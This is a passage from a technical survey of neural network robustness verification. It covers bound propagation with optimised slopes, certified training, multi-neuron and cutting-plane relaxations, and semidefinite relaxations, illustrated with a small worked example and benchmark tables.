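Gradient descent can get stuck on this function. Near (0, 0) the bound equals 1/4 + s2·(1/2 − s1), so no small change to the slopes brings it below 1/4, and gradient descent started at (0, 0) stays there. Raising s1 to 1 while s2 is 0 leaves the bound unchanged, and then raising s2 to 1/4 lowers it. But gradient descent doesn't take the first step, because the gradient with respect to s1 is zero at (0, 0).

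The dual of Dvijotham and colleagues stays convex, so it avoids this problem, but the substitution gives a reasonable bound from the first pass. Getting stuck does not affect soundness, since any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound.

### Optimising the slopes

Wong and Kolter noted that the slopes could be optimised but kept them fixed. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) optimised them by projected gradient descent, a method now known as α-CROWN. Each iteration runs the backward pass, differentiates the bound with respect to every slope, takes a step, and moves any slope outside [0, 1] back to the nearest end. The slopes usually start at CROWN's values, as *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) points out that with zero iterations and slopes of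 0 or 1, the method is DeepPoly.

For x1 − y1 − y2, CROWN starts at slopes (1, 1) with a bound of 1. The gradient there is (1, 1) if we take the derivative of |s1 − s2| at its kink to be zero. Two gradient descent steps of size 1/4 move the slopes to (3/4, 3/4), where the bound is 1/2, and then to (1/2, 1/2), where it is 0.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the range [l, u] of every hidden neuron stays fixed, the best slopes give exactly the optimum of the triangle linear program. Optimising the slopes would then only be a faster way of solving that program. However, the ranges also come from backward passes with slopes of their own, and better slopes in those passes narrow the ranges and shrink the triangles in later layers. A linear program cannot optimise the ranges in this way, because treating l and u as variables would put products and quotients of variables into its constraints.

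As an example, we can add a third neuron to the two-neuron network, with input z = x1 − y1 − y2 and output y3, and maximise y3. (A network can carry x1 forward through a neuron that is always on.) The input z is never positive, so y3 is always 0. CROWN's slopes give the bounds −2 ≤ z ≤ 1, so CROWN treats the neuron as unstable and bounds its output above by the chord y3 ≤ (z + 2)/3.

| Method | Bound on y3 |
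|---|---|
| Backward pass with CROWN's slopes | 1 |
| Linear program with the range [−2, 1] | 2/3 |
| Backward pass after optimising the slopes of the first two neurons | 0 |

The linear program's constraints imply that the third neuron's input is at most 0, but the program still uses the chord drawn for an upper limit of 1, which has height 2/3 at zero. The backward pass with slopes of 1/2 gives an upper limit of 0. The third neuron is then off over the whole region and needs no triangle.

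Xu and colleagues saw the same effect on a real network. With heuristic slopes, the backward pass was much looser than a linear program built on the same ranges, but after a short optimisation it was tighter. A new linear program built on the improved ranges was slightly tighter again. However, each backward pass gives a feasible dual solution of some triangle program, so its bound cannot be tighter than that of a linear program that also computes every hidden range by linear programming. Salman and colleagues measured that stronger program, and their barrier still applies.

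Each bound on a hidden neuron could have its own slopes for all earlier neurons. Wang and colleagues calculate that a network with L layers of d neurons each would then have on the order of L²d² slopes, too many to optimise efficiently. They let all neurons in a layer share one set of slopes for the earlier neurons, which reduces the number to the order of L²d.

Xu and colleagues tested α-CROWN inside branch and bound on three CIFAR-10 networks, with a one-hour limit per property. The table shows average times in seconds. The first column covers properties of medium difficulty on the base network. "One at a time" means the verifier splits a single case at each step instead of a batch of several hundred.

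| Bounding method | Base, medium | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 1,335 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Backward pass, slopes not optimised, in batches | 1,470 | 3,457 | 2,998 |
| Backward pass, slopes optimised, one at a time | 361 | 737 | 287 |
| Backward pass, slopes optimised, in batches | 42 | 375 | 82 |
| Lagrangian decomposition | 52 | 511 | 230 |

Although each unoptimised pass was fast, verification took slightly longer overall than with the linear programs, even on a graphics processor, because the loose bounds forced the verifier to examine far more cases. Optimisation tightened the bounds enough to make verification faster, using only 100 steps for the first bound and 10 for each later case. The optimised method has a large advantage over Lagrangian decomposition on the deep network but none on the hardest properties of the base network, where the two methods took 634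 and 628 seconds.

### What remains after optimisation

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of looseness in bound propagation. Functional loss comes from a poor choice of lines over a given set of pre-activation values, and geometric loss comes from using a set that is too large. The paper shows that α-CROWN has no functional loss over a layer's box of ranges, because for any coefficients on the layer's outputs, some choice of slopes gives the exact optimum over that box.

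The loss therefore comes entirely from geometry, as with the square around the diamond in the two-neuron network. The problem is worse when the input region is a ball, because the corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Chiu and colleagues compute their linear bounds over a smaller set that accounts for the linear map from the previous layer. For input changes of limited Euclidean length, they report gains of 17% to 57.5% in verified accuracy over earlier methods on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

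A verifier can also lose precision in the last step, when it maximises g_0 · x over the inputs. This step is exact when the input region is a box. But in control problems the region often has slanted sides or a hole, and verifiers usually put a box around it. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2027) instead divides the region into convex pieces and solves a small linear program on each. The largest result is the exact maximum of g_0 · x over the region. These programs are quick to solve because their only variables are the network's inputs, and there may be only a few of those.

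One of their tests concerns a spacecraft approaching a dock. The spacecraft's position must lie inside an octagon but outside the docking area, and its velocity must lie inside a second octagon. To prove one of the speed limits, the verifier has to show that a certain function is negative throughout this region. The final linear bound reaches a maximum of 23.1 over the surrounding box, at a corner outside the region. Its maximum over the region itself is −0.82, which proves the property without splitting.

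On the hardest benchmark region, the method reduced the number of cases by a factor of 47. The linear function is no tighter, because the backward pass still derives it over the surrounding box. The method doesn't help when the region is already a box, as it is for small changes to an image.

### Training against the bound

The backward pass consists of multiplications, additions and comparisons, so a program can differentiate the bound with respect to the network's weights, including the effect of the weights on l and u. Wong and Kolter used this to train networks that are easier to certify. For a training image, let B_i be the upper bound on the score of wrong label i minus the score of the right label. They minimise

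```
log( 1 + sum over wrong labels i of exp(B_i) )
```

This is the usual cross-entropy loss with each score difference replaced by its upper bound. No permitted change to the image can raise a difference above its bound, so the result is at least as large as the loss under the worst permitted attack.

On MNIST this gave the guarantee reported earlier, of at most 5.82 percent error. That was a large advance in 2018, when the only comparable guarantee was 35 percent, from a semidefinite method. For correctly classified images, the certified distance to the nearest change of label rose from about 0.007 after ordinary training to about 0.1. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images, the guarantee was at most 34.53 percent error and an attack caused 31.63 percent error, so the bound was again fairly tight. But ordinary test error more than doubled, from 9.36 to 21.73 percent.

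A user can run the same check on a new image without knowing its label. If the check succeeds for the network's predicted label, the image cannot be an altered version, within ε, of an image that the network correctly classifies under another label. The check fails on every such altered image, but it also fails on some unaltered ones.

The bound contains ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in g_0, and this term pushes weights towards zero during training. Many of the filters in the MNIST network became sparse, and some ended up all zero. In the network's third layer, about 90 percent of the neurons were off over the whole region around a typical image.

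A tight bound therefore does not always mean that the network is good. Wong and Kolter trained a small network to recognise human activities from phone sensors, using several values of ε. At the largest, ε = 1, the ordinary error, the error under attack and the guaranteed error were all 81.80 percent. One would expect identical figures if the network gave the same answer for every input, and such a network is easy to verify.

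Training the MNIST network also took about five hours on one graphics processor, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Some runs failed to converge unless they started with ε = 0.05 and raised it gradually. Computing the hidden ranges required a pass for every input dimension, which ruled out large images. Optimising the slopes would add an inner loop to every training step. To avoid this, *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), which trains networks to choose operating settings for an electricity grid, uses plain CROWN bounds during training.

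Training with tighter bounds does not always produce better networks. Salman and colleagues point to work by Gowal and colleagues in 2018, who trained with interval arithmetic, the loosest method discussed here. With careful tuning, their networks reached the best verified accuracy known at the time. Training changes the network to suit the bound, so a bound that is loose on existing networks can still work well as a training loss.

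How smoothly the bound varies with the weights may also matter. CROWN's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when u reaches |l|. In the two-neuron network, the bound on −y1 is 0 when the slope is 0 and 2 when the slope is 1. An arbitrarily small change in a weight can therefore change the loss abruptly, which can make gradient descent harder. Interval bounds change continuously. Smoothness cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Wong and Kolter's slope u/(u − l) has no such jump.

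## Adding constraints that link neurons

Extra linear inequalities can remove some of the false points that the triangles allow. In the two-neuron network, adding either two inequalities that each link one neuron to its inputs or a single inequality that links both neurons lowers the bound from 3 to the exact answer of 2. A large network has far too many such inequalities to write down, so a verifier needs fast ways to find useful ones and to compute bounds with them.

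### One neuron and its inputs

Take a neuron y = ReLU(w · x + b) with a known range for each input x_i. Let L_i be the end of the range that makes w_i·x_i smallest and U_i the other end, so that L_i is the larger number when the weight is negative. Let s be the neuron's switch, 1 for on and 0 for off. In 2020, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues gave one inequality for every subset I of the inputs:

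```
y  ≤  sum over i in I of  w_i·(x_i − L_i·(1 − s))
      +  s·( b + sum over i not in I of  w_i·U_i )
```

If the neuron is off, the right-hand side is a sum of nonnegative terms w_i·(x_i − L_i), and y is 0. If it is on, the right-hand side is w · x + b with every input outside I set to the bound that maximizes the sum. The inequality therefore holds in both cases. Putting all the inputs in I, or none, gives the two upper bounds of the ordinary switch encoding, which together produce the triangle's chord. The triangle uses only these two of the 2^d possible subsets for a neuron with d inputs.

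In the two-neuron network, putting only x2 in I gives y1 ≤ 1 + x2 for the first neuron and y2 ≤ 1 − x2 for the second. Adding these inequalities gives y1 + y2 ≤ 2, which is enough to prove the limit of 2.5. The dual that gave each neuron its own copy of the inputs also gave a bound of 2, because it uses the same convex hull.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* describes this hull without the switch. Let ℓ(I) be the value of w · x + b when the inputs in I are at L_i and all the others are at U_i. The upper side of the hull consists of the inequalities

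```
y  ≤  sum over i in I of  w_i·(x_i − L_i)  +  ℓ(I)·(x_h − L_h)/(U_h − L_h)
```

for every subset I and input h outside it such that ℓ(I) ≥ 0 but ℓ(I with h added) < 0. To see where they come from, start with every input at L_i and move the inputs to U_i one at a time. The output stays at 0 until some input h raises it to ℓ(I), where I contains the inputs that have not yet moved. Each of those then adds its full contribution. Different orders give different inequalities. There are two for a neuron with two inputs, but there can be about 5 × 10^30 for a neuron with 100.

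The verifier can still easily find the constraint that a given point violates most. It computes how far each input lies from L_i towards U_i, as a fraction of the range. It then sorts the inputs by this fraction, smallest first, and adds them to I for as long as ℓ(I) stays non-negative. The first input that would make ℓ(I) negative is h. This procedure takes time proportional to d·log d, which a refinement reduces to d.

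At the false optimum (1, 0), where the triangles allow y1 = 1.5, x1 has moved all the way across its range and x2 has moved halfway. So I contains x2, h is x1, and the inequality is y1 ≤ 1 + x2, which limits y1 to 1 at this point. The same steps for the second neuron give y2 ≤ 1 − x2, and one round closes the gap. If the solver had returned (1, 1), which is also optimal for the relaxation, the first round would have produced only y2 ≤ 1 − x2. The bound would have stayed at 3, now reached at (1, −1), and closing the gap would have taken a second round.

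The hull's improvement over the triangle at a single point can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. But the hull is computed for inputs that range over a box, so in later layers it doesn't account for dependencies between the previous layer's outputs. It also doesn't use pre-activation bounds tighter than those from interval arithmetic. De Palma, Behl and colleagues found a case where leaving out these tighter bounds made the result looser than the triangle's, so their version also keeps the triangle's constraints.

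*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* tests two algorithms. OptC2V solves the triangle program, adds the most violated inequality for every earlier neuron, and solves again, for three rounds. FastC2V starts with a backward pass like DeepPoly's, then runs forwards from the maximising input to get a value for every hidden neuron. It replaces the chord wherever that value violates one of the new inequalities, and repeats the backward pass once. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method proved robust, with the average time per image. kPoly, described below, ran on a different machine.

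| Method | MNIST, 6 × 100 | MNIST, 9 × 200 | MNIST, small convolutional | CIFAR-10, small convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 162 (0.9 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 274 (5.3 s) | 390 (15 s) |
| Triangle linear program | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 242 (23 s) | 373 (38 s) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 436 (55 s) | 398 (105 s) |
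| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 347 | 399 |
| Attack failed | 842 | 911 | 746 | 482 |

Choosing one good linear upper bound for each neuron, as FastC2V does, helped more than solving the triangle program exactly with worse bounds. FastC2V proved more images robust than the triangle program on six of the seven networks in the full experiment, and it was always faster. On the first network in the table, the triangle program proved 41 more images robust than DeepPoly and took 50 seconds per image, while FastC2V proved 119 more than DeepPoly and took 8 seconds per image.

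### A dual that stores only a few multipliers

OptC2V's running times are a reason to use a dual, but the dual needs a multiplier for every inequality. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so a verifier can leave almost all of them at zero without storing them. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach in a solver called Active Set.

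The solver begins with 500 steps on the multipliers of the triangle program. It then takes the values that maximise the current Lagrangian and, at each neuron, finds the inequality they violate most. With the switch s included, this needs only one comparison per input. The size of the violation is the rate at which the bound falls as that inequality's multiplier rises from zero, so adding the multiplier for the most violated inequality has the steepest immediate effect. The solver adds two multipliers per neuron every 450 steps, up to seven. The maximising values are generally not a solution of the linear program, so the choice is a heuristic, and waiting for convergence before adding more multipliers has no theoretical benefit.

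In the two-neuron network, give y1 ≤ 1 + x2 and y2 ≤ 1 − x2 the same multiplier q and leave the rest at zero. The Lagrangian is

```
y1 + y2 + q·(1 + x2 − y1) + q·(1 − x2 − y2)  =  (1 − q)·(y1 + y2) + 2q
```

With y1 and y2 between 0 and 2, the bound is 4 − 2q for q up to 1 and 2q for larger q. The bound is exact at q = 1, and any q from 0.75 to 1.25 is enough to prove the limit of 2.5.

Memory limits how many multipliers Active Set can hold. A second solver, Saddle Point, avoids this limit by storing only a few sums over all the multipliers, which are enough to evaluate the bound. But it has to cap the total of each neuron's multipliers, and a cap that is too low loosens the bound.

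On a CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 5/255 per pixel, 600 steps of Active Set gave better average bounds than Gurobi with one added inequality per neuron, in about a twentieth of the time. Active Set ran on a GPU and Gurobi did not, but Active Set also gave better bounds in less time when both ran on CPUs.

De Palma and colleagues also used the solver inside branch and bound, on the three CIFAR-10 networks from the earlier comparisons of dual solvers. They kept a triangle dual, which takes little computation, for subproblems that seemed easy and ran 100 steps of Active Set on the others. Average time fell from 884 seconds with the proximal solver for the decomposed dual to 415 on the base network, from 568 to 163 on the wide one and from 281 to 200 on the deep one. On the base network, the number of subproblems fell from about 83,000 to 10,000. Gurobi with one added inequality per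 neuron needed 1,572 subproblems there but took 949 seconds.

Tightening further, with 600 steps instead of 100, reduced the average verification time to 360 seconds on the base network and 148 on the deep one, but increased it to 181 on the wide one. With 1,650 steps, verification was slower than with 600 on all three networks.

### Several neurons at once

Some gaps remain even with the full hull of each neuron over its inputs. Soltanalian's Max-Cut network for three points joined by three edges has a true maximum of 2, but these hulls give 3. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, relax k neurons of a layer together, a method they call k-ReLU. It has four steps:

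1. Choose a group of k unstable neurons.
2. Compute upper bounds on every combination of their pre-activation values with coefficients −1, 0 and 1. There are 3^k − 1 of these, so 8 for two neurons and 26 for three.
3. Split the resulting region into the 2^k on/off cases.
4. Compute the convex hull of the pieces and add its inequalities to the linear program.

One of their own examples contains the same two neurons a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2. Step 2 recovers the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 2, and the hull contains the inequality

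```
2·y1 + 2·y2 − a − b  ≤  2
```

In each on/off case, the joint inequality reduces to one side of the diamond. For instance, when both neurons are on, it becomes a + b ≤ 2. Since a + b = 2·x1, the joint inequality implies y1 + y2 ≤ 1 + x1 ≤ 2, so this one inequality is enough for the exact answer.

The choice of groups can determine whether the method helps. In the Max-Cut network, suppose one group contains ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x3) and ReLU(x3 − x1). Their pre-activation values add up to zero and none exceeds 1 in absolute value, so their outputs add up to at most 1. The outputs of the other three neurons also add up to at most 1, so the bound is exactly 2. But if one group contains ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1) and ReLU(x1 − x3), and the other contains the rest, the bound stays at 3. Singh and colleagues group the neurons whose triangles have the largest areas. All six triangles have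 the same area here, so this rule does not favor either grouping.

Computing the hull for a group of k neurons can take time exponential in k, so the exact version uses k = 2 or 3. For larger groups, Singh and colleagues combine the hulls of all smaller subsets of a given size. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that joint relaxations remain incomplete for general ReLU networks, so even groups of unlimited size would not remove every gap.

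On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, the box around the possible outputs had a volume of 4.5 × 10^14 with single neurons, 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs and 3.0 × 10^5 with triples. Because the network has ten outputs, the 1.5-billion-fold reduction in volume from single neurons to triples makes each output's range only about eight times narrower on average.

kPoly combines k-ReLU with DeepPoly. On the same network it proved 506 images robust, while RefineZono, an earlier verifier that relaxes neurons singly, proved 316. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) notes that k-ReLU can be added to any method that works with pre-activation bounds, including the dual ones. kPoly's average times on the tested networks ranged from 40 seconds to 8 minutes per image. Its results are close to OptC2V's on most networks in the table above, although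 the two methods add different information, so combining them might prove more.

*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) replaces the exact hull computation with approximation algorithms from computational geometry and extends the approach to any nonlinear activation function. The paper reports proving robustness for up to 14 percent more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, up to 30 percent more on sigmoid networks and up to 34 percent more on tanh networks.

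### Joint constraints for only a few neurons

Most joint constraints have little effect on the final bound. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) therefore computes them for only two or three neurons at a time. After a DeepPoly pass, the method fixes each unstable neuron in each of its phases, derives bounds on the network's output, and scores the neuron by the average width of those bounds. It then picks the highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score. This adapts a branch-and-bound rule for choosing which neuron to split.

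The new constraints combine the chosen neurons with coefficients −1, 0 and 1, which allows 4 combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. For each combination, the method uses a dual to find the tightest valid constant in every on/off case of the chosen neurons. It keeps the loosest of these constants, which is valid in all cases. Linear programs then use the constraints to narrow the ranges of other neurons, and the procedure can repeat up to ten times.

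The researchers added this to the verifier Marabou as a step before its search, because running it on every subproblem would have taken too long. They gave each of 344 robustness queries on MNIST networks just under four hours on a two-core machine.

| First step | Queries settled | Average time on settled queries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly only | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint constraints for selected neurons | 301 | 619 s |
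| Joint constraints for groups throughout the network | 94 | 4,622 s |

About two thirds of the improvement over DeepPoly came from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number of queries settled rose from 33 to 98. Results on another network did not improve, and many easy queries took longer. On a network with softmax and multiplication, adding constraints throughout the network settled all 36 queries, while the selective method settled only 29. The average times cover different sets of queries, so they are weak evidence of speed on any one query. The experiments did not include k-ReLU, PRIMA or a verifier that runs on a GPU.

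### Cuts inside the backward pass

Most of the methods above need a linear programming solver or a special dual to use their inequalities. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which can include any linear cut in the backward pass. These cuts can combine pre-activation values, outputs and switches from any layers.

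Each cut gets a multiplier β ≥ 0. For a cut without switches, the recursion from the previous section changes as follows:

```
g_k    =  W_(k+1)ᵀ ν_(k+1)  −  β·(the cut's coefficients on h_k)
ν_k    =  (the usual rule applied to g_k)  −  β·(the cut's coefficients on z_k)
bound  =  the usual bound  +  β·(the cut's right-hand side)
```

If the cut also contains a neuron's switch with coefficient q, the chord's coefficient changes from g·u/(u − l) to (g·u − β·q)/(u − l), limited to the range from 0 to g. The slack term also changes. The cut has no effect when β = 0. Gradient descent can optimise the multipliers together with the slopes.

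With the joint inequality 2·y1 + 2·y2 − a − b ≤ 2, the first line gives g = 1 − 2β for both neurons in the example. For β up to 1/2, the second line gives ν = (1 − 2β)/2 + β = 1/2, so the input coefficients stay at (1, 0). The box still contributes 1, the slack from the chords falls from 2 to 2 − 4β, and the cut adds 2β. The bound is therefore 3 − 2β, which falls to 2 at β = 1/2. Reaching this value does not require a linear programming solver.

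Zhang and colleagues got their cuts from CPLEX, a commercial mixed-integer solver. Such solvers are slow at verifying large networks, but before they start branching they often find strong inequalities that connect neurons across several layers. They ran CPLEX on CPUs with its branching turned off, while the verifier ran its own branch and bound on a GPU. The verifier collected new cuts as CPLEX found them and worked on the easiest subproblems first, leaving the hard ones until it had more cuts.

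The next table compares average times and timeouts on the same three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per property. β-CROWN is the same verifier without cuts.

| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Set | 382 s (7%) | 166 s (3%) | 190 s (2%) |
| Mixed-integer solver with α-CROWN's ranges | 336 s (3%) | 204 s (0%) | 77 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |
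| GCP-CROWN | 4.1 s (0%) | 3.0 s (0%) | 3.9 s (0%) |

The averages exaggerate the benefit for a typical property. On the base network, three timeouts account for 108 seconds of β-CROWN's 118-second average. The cuts helped because they settled those properties, and the average number of branches fell from about 208,000 to 2,600. On the deep network, where β-CROWN had no timeouts, the cuts saved less than two seconds. Active Set also used a different rule for choosing splits, so its results do not isolate the effect of its constraints.

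### Cuts from finished branches

On networks with millions of parameters, a mixed-integer solver may run out of time before it returns any cuts. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) presents BICCOS, a method that instead derives cuts from the cases that branch and bound has already proved safe.

Suppose the verifier has proved the property for all inputs that turn the neurons in a set P on and those in a set N off. Any counterexample must then differ from this pattern in at least one place, which gives the cut

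```
(sum of s over P)  −  (sum of s over N)  ≤  (number of neurons in P) − 1
```

Unlike the cuts above, this one can remove behavior the network can produce. It removes only inputs that the verifier has already shown to be safe, so it cannot remove a counterexample. The resulting bound covers only the remaining inputs, so it may be lower than the network's true maximum.

In the two-neuron network with the limit of 2.5, the case with both neurons on has a maximum of 2, so it is safe and the cut s1 + s2 ≤ 1 can exclude it. Because y1 ≤ 2·s1 and y2 ≤ 2·s2, adding this cut to the original linear program gives y1 + y2 ≤ 2.

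However, the cut is useless in the rest of the search that produced it, because every other branch has already turned at least one of the two neurons off and so satisfies the cut anyway. BICCOS gets around this in two ways. First, it tries to shorten the cut by dropping the splits that improved the bound least and whose multipliers are zero, then checks whether the proof still works. For instance, every input with b off is safe, not only those with a on, so dropping a gives the stronger cut s2 ≥ 1, which also applies where the verifier has not yet split b. Second, BICCOS explores several shallow search trees before the main one, since a cut from one tree can remove cases in another.

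On two 2024 competition benchmarks with large image classifiers, GCP-CROWN with CPLEX's cuts proved no more properties than β-CROWN. BICCOS raised the number proved from 119 to 125 on CIFAR-100 and from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet. At most 168 and 157 properties could be proved, because attacks had found counterexamples to the others. Ladner and colleagues list both GCP-CROWN and BICCOS among the techniques in the 2026 version of α,β-CROWN.

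### What the extra time buys

Zhou and colleagues also compared several methods on networks trained mostly against attacks, using 200 images per network. The table shows the share of images proved robust and the average time per image. The last column gives the share of images on which an attack failed.

| Network | PRIMA | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, A-Adv | 44.5% (136 s) | 71.0% (3.5 s) | 70.5% (7.3 s) | 75.5% (13 s) | 76.5% |
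| CIFAR-10, A-Adv | 41.5% (4.8 s) | 45.5% (5.2 s) | 48.5% (4.8 s) | 49.0% (4.3 s) | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, A-Mix | 37.5% (34 s) | 42.5% (4.8 s) | 47.5% (9.7 s) | 48.5% (10 s) | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, B-Adv | 38.0% (344 s) | 47.5% (6.4 s) | 49.0% (10 s) | 54.5% (18 s) | 65.0% |

PRIMA's times come from earlier experiments, but a difference in hardware would not explain why it proved fewer images. PRIMA uses tighter constraints than β-CROWN but does not split into cases. On these networks, splitting with plain triangles was more effective and usually much faster. Combining the two approaches did not reverse the result. MN-BaB, which uses PRIMA's kind of joint constraints inside branch and bound, proved 42.5 percent of images on the CIFAR-10 A-Adv network in 68 seconds per image and 35.0 percent on A-Mix in 140 seconds, with a longer time limit than β-CROWN.

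GCP-CROWN and BICCOS take a few seconds longer per image than β-CROWN, partly because they solve harder images that β-CROWN does not. The verifier can reuse each cut in many subproblems, which spreads the time spent finding it over the whole search. The benefit varies widely between networks. On the MNIST network, the solver's cuts slightly lowered the share of images verified, while BICCOS came within one percentage point of the upper bound set by the attack. On CIFAR-10 B-Adv, BICCOS verified seven percentage points more of the images than β-CROWN but left more than ten percent undecided.

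## Semidefinite relaxations and their duals

A semidefinite relaxation includes products of variables, such as a² or a·b, as well as the variables themselves, so it preserves some of the correlations between neurons that the triangle relaxation loses. On the two-neuron network, its bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This is tight enough to prove the limit of 2.5, unlike the triangle relaxation's bound of 3, but too loose to prove a limit of 2.2, which also holds.

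### A ReLU as a quadratic equation

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from an exact description of y = ReLU(z):

```
y ≥ 0
y ≥ z
y² = y·z
```

The equation y(y − z) = 0 requires y to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z make it the larger of the two. The range of an input can also be written as a quadratic constraint, since l ≤ x ≤ u is equivalent to x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

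Let v be a vector containing the number 1 and all the variables, and let P = v·vᵀ, the matrix of all products of two entries of v. Each constraint above is linear in the entries of P. The reformulation is exact and the problem is still hard, but all the difficulty is now in the requirement that P has the form v·vᵀ.

Raghunathan and colleagues drop that requirement but keep two of its consequences, that the entry for 1·1 equals 1 and that P has no negative eigenvalue. The second holds whenever P = v·vᵀ, because wᵀPw = (w·v)² is never negative. The matrices with no negative eigenvalue form a convex set, so the relaxed problem is convex. It is a semidefinite program, which general-purpose solvers can handle.

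### The example with vectors in place of numbers

A symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue exactly when its entries are the dot products of some list of vectors. The relaxation therefore replaces every number with a vector. The number 1 becomes a vector e of length 1, and each variable's value is its vector's dot product with e. If all the vectors point along e, they behave like ordinary numbers. The relaxation's slack comes from allowing vectors that point in other directions.

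In the two-neuron network, the input constraints x1² ≤ 1 and x2² ≤ 1 now limit the lengths of the vectors x1 and x2 to 1. The equation y1² = y1·a makes y1 perpendicular to y1 − a, which puts y1 on the sphere that has a as a diameter. The centre of this sphere is a/2 and its radius is |a|/2, so

```
value of y1  ≤  (value of a + |a|)/2
```

The same holds for y2 and b. Since a + b = 2·x1, adding the two gives

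```
value of y1 + y2  ≤  value of x1 + (|a| + |b|)/2
```

The value of x1 is at most 1. The lengths of a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2 satisfy |a|² + |b|² = 2|x1|² + 2|x2|² ≤ 4, so |a| + |b| is largest when both lengths are √2, which gives a bound of 1 + √2. The relaxation reaches this bound when x1 = e and x2 is a unit vector perpendicular to e. Each output then has a value of about 1.21, while the real network gives 1.

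The triangle relaxations are looser because they constrain a and b separately. At their false optimum, a and b are each a weighted average of 2 and −2, so a² and b² both average 4. The semidefinite relaxation limits the sum of these averages to 4, so either neuron can behave this way, but not both.

The same geometry applies to Soltanalian's Max-Cut network for three points, whose true maximum is 2. The three inputs become points in a ball of radius 1/2, and the output is at most the perimeter of the triangle they form, which cannot exceed 3√3/2, or about 2.60. This semidefinite bound is tighter than the bound of 3 obtained from the convex hull of each neuron over its inputs. On the two-neuron network, the semidefinite bound is looser than the hull bound, which is exactly 2.

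Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the semidefinite relaxation's advantage over the triangle relaxation can grow with the size of the network. They take one hidden layer with m neurons and d inputs between −1 and 1, set every weight to +1 or −1 at random, and maximise the sum of the outputs. With all inputs at zero, each triangle allows an output of d/2, so the linear program's bound is at least md/2. With very high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. Typical inputs give a total output of about 0.4·m√d, so when there are at least as many neurons as inputs, the semidefinite bound grows no faster than the true maximum.

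### When triangles are tighter

For a single neuron in isolation, the triangle is the convex hull, so no convex relaxation can be tighter. With a known range [l, u] for z, the semidefinite relaxation allows

```
y  ≤  ( z + √((l + u)z − lu) )/2
```

When l = −u, this curve coincides with the chord, which is why the triangles had no advantage in the example. Otherwise, the curve meets the chord at both ends of the range and lies above it in between. For a barely unstable neuron with l = −0.01 and u = 2, the chord allows an output of 0.01 at z = 0, while the curve allows 0.07.

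The quadratic constraints are loose even for a stable neuron. If z lies between 1 and 3, the neuron is always on and its output should equal z, but at z = 2 the constraints allow an output of 2.12. A verifier can avoid this by treating stable neurons as linear. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) remove these neurons from the semidefinite program, which also makes the matrix smaller.

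The remedy for unstable neurons is to add the triangle's chord as a linear constraint. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, credit this to Batten and colleagues, who had noticed in 2021 that the semidefinite bound was sometimes looser than the linear program's. Boyer and colleagues also add the chord, along with products of valid linear inequalities. They replace the separate problem for each wrong label with a single problem that has a 0-or-1 variable for each label, where the variables add up to 1. The objective multiplies each variable by its label's score, which suits a relaxation that already represents products.

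On trained networks, the benefit from joint constraints was usually much larger than the loss on single neurons. Raghunathan and colleagues tested three MNIST networks with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. For a four-layer network trained against an attack, the semidefinite relaxation guaranteed an error of at most 18 percent, while the attack caused 9 percent error. The linear program, using the same interval ranges, certified nothing. For a network trained against Wong and Kolter's bound, the semidefinite relaxation guaranteed at most 20 percent error and the linear program 22 percent, even though training had used the linear relaxation.

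The third network had been trained against an earlier semidefinite bound, which guaranteed at most 35 percent error. The new relaxation lowered this bound to 20 percent, compared with a reported 97 percent for the linear program. But *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) later reported about 60 percent for the linear program on the same network, so the 97 percent figure probably exaggerates the difference between the two relaxations.

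The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with about 5 minutes for the linear program. Memory was a more serious obstacle for the semidefinite program, because general-purpose solvers need memory proportional to the fourth power of the number of neurons.

### Moving the quadratic constraints

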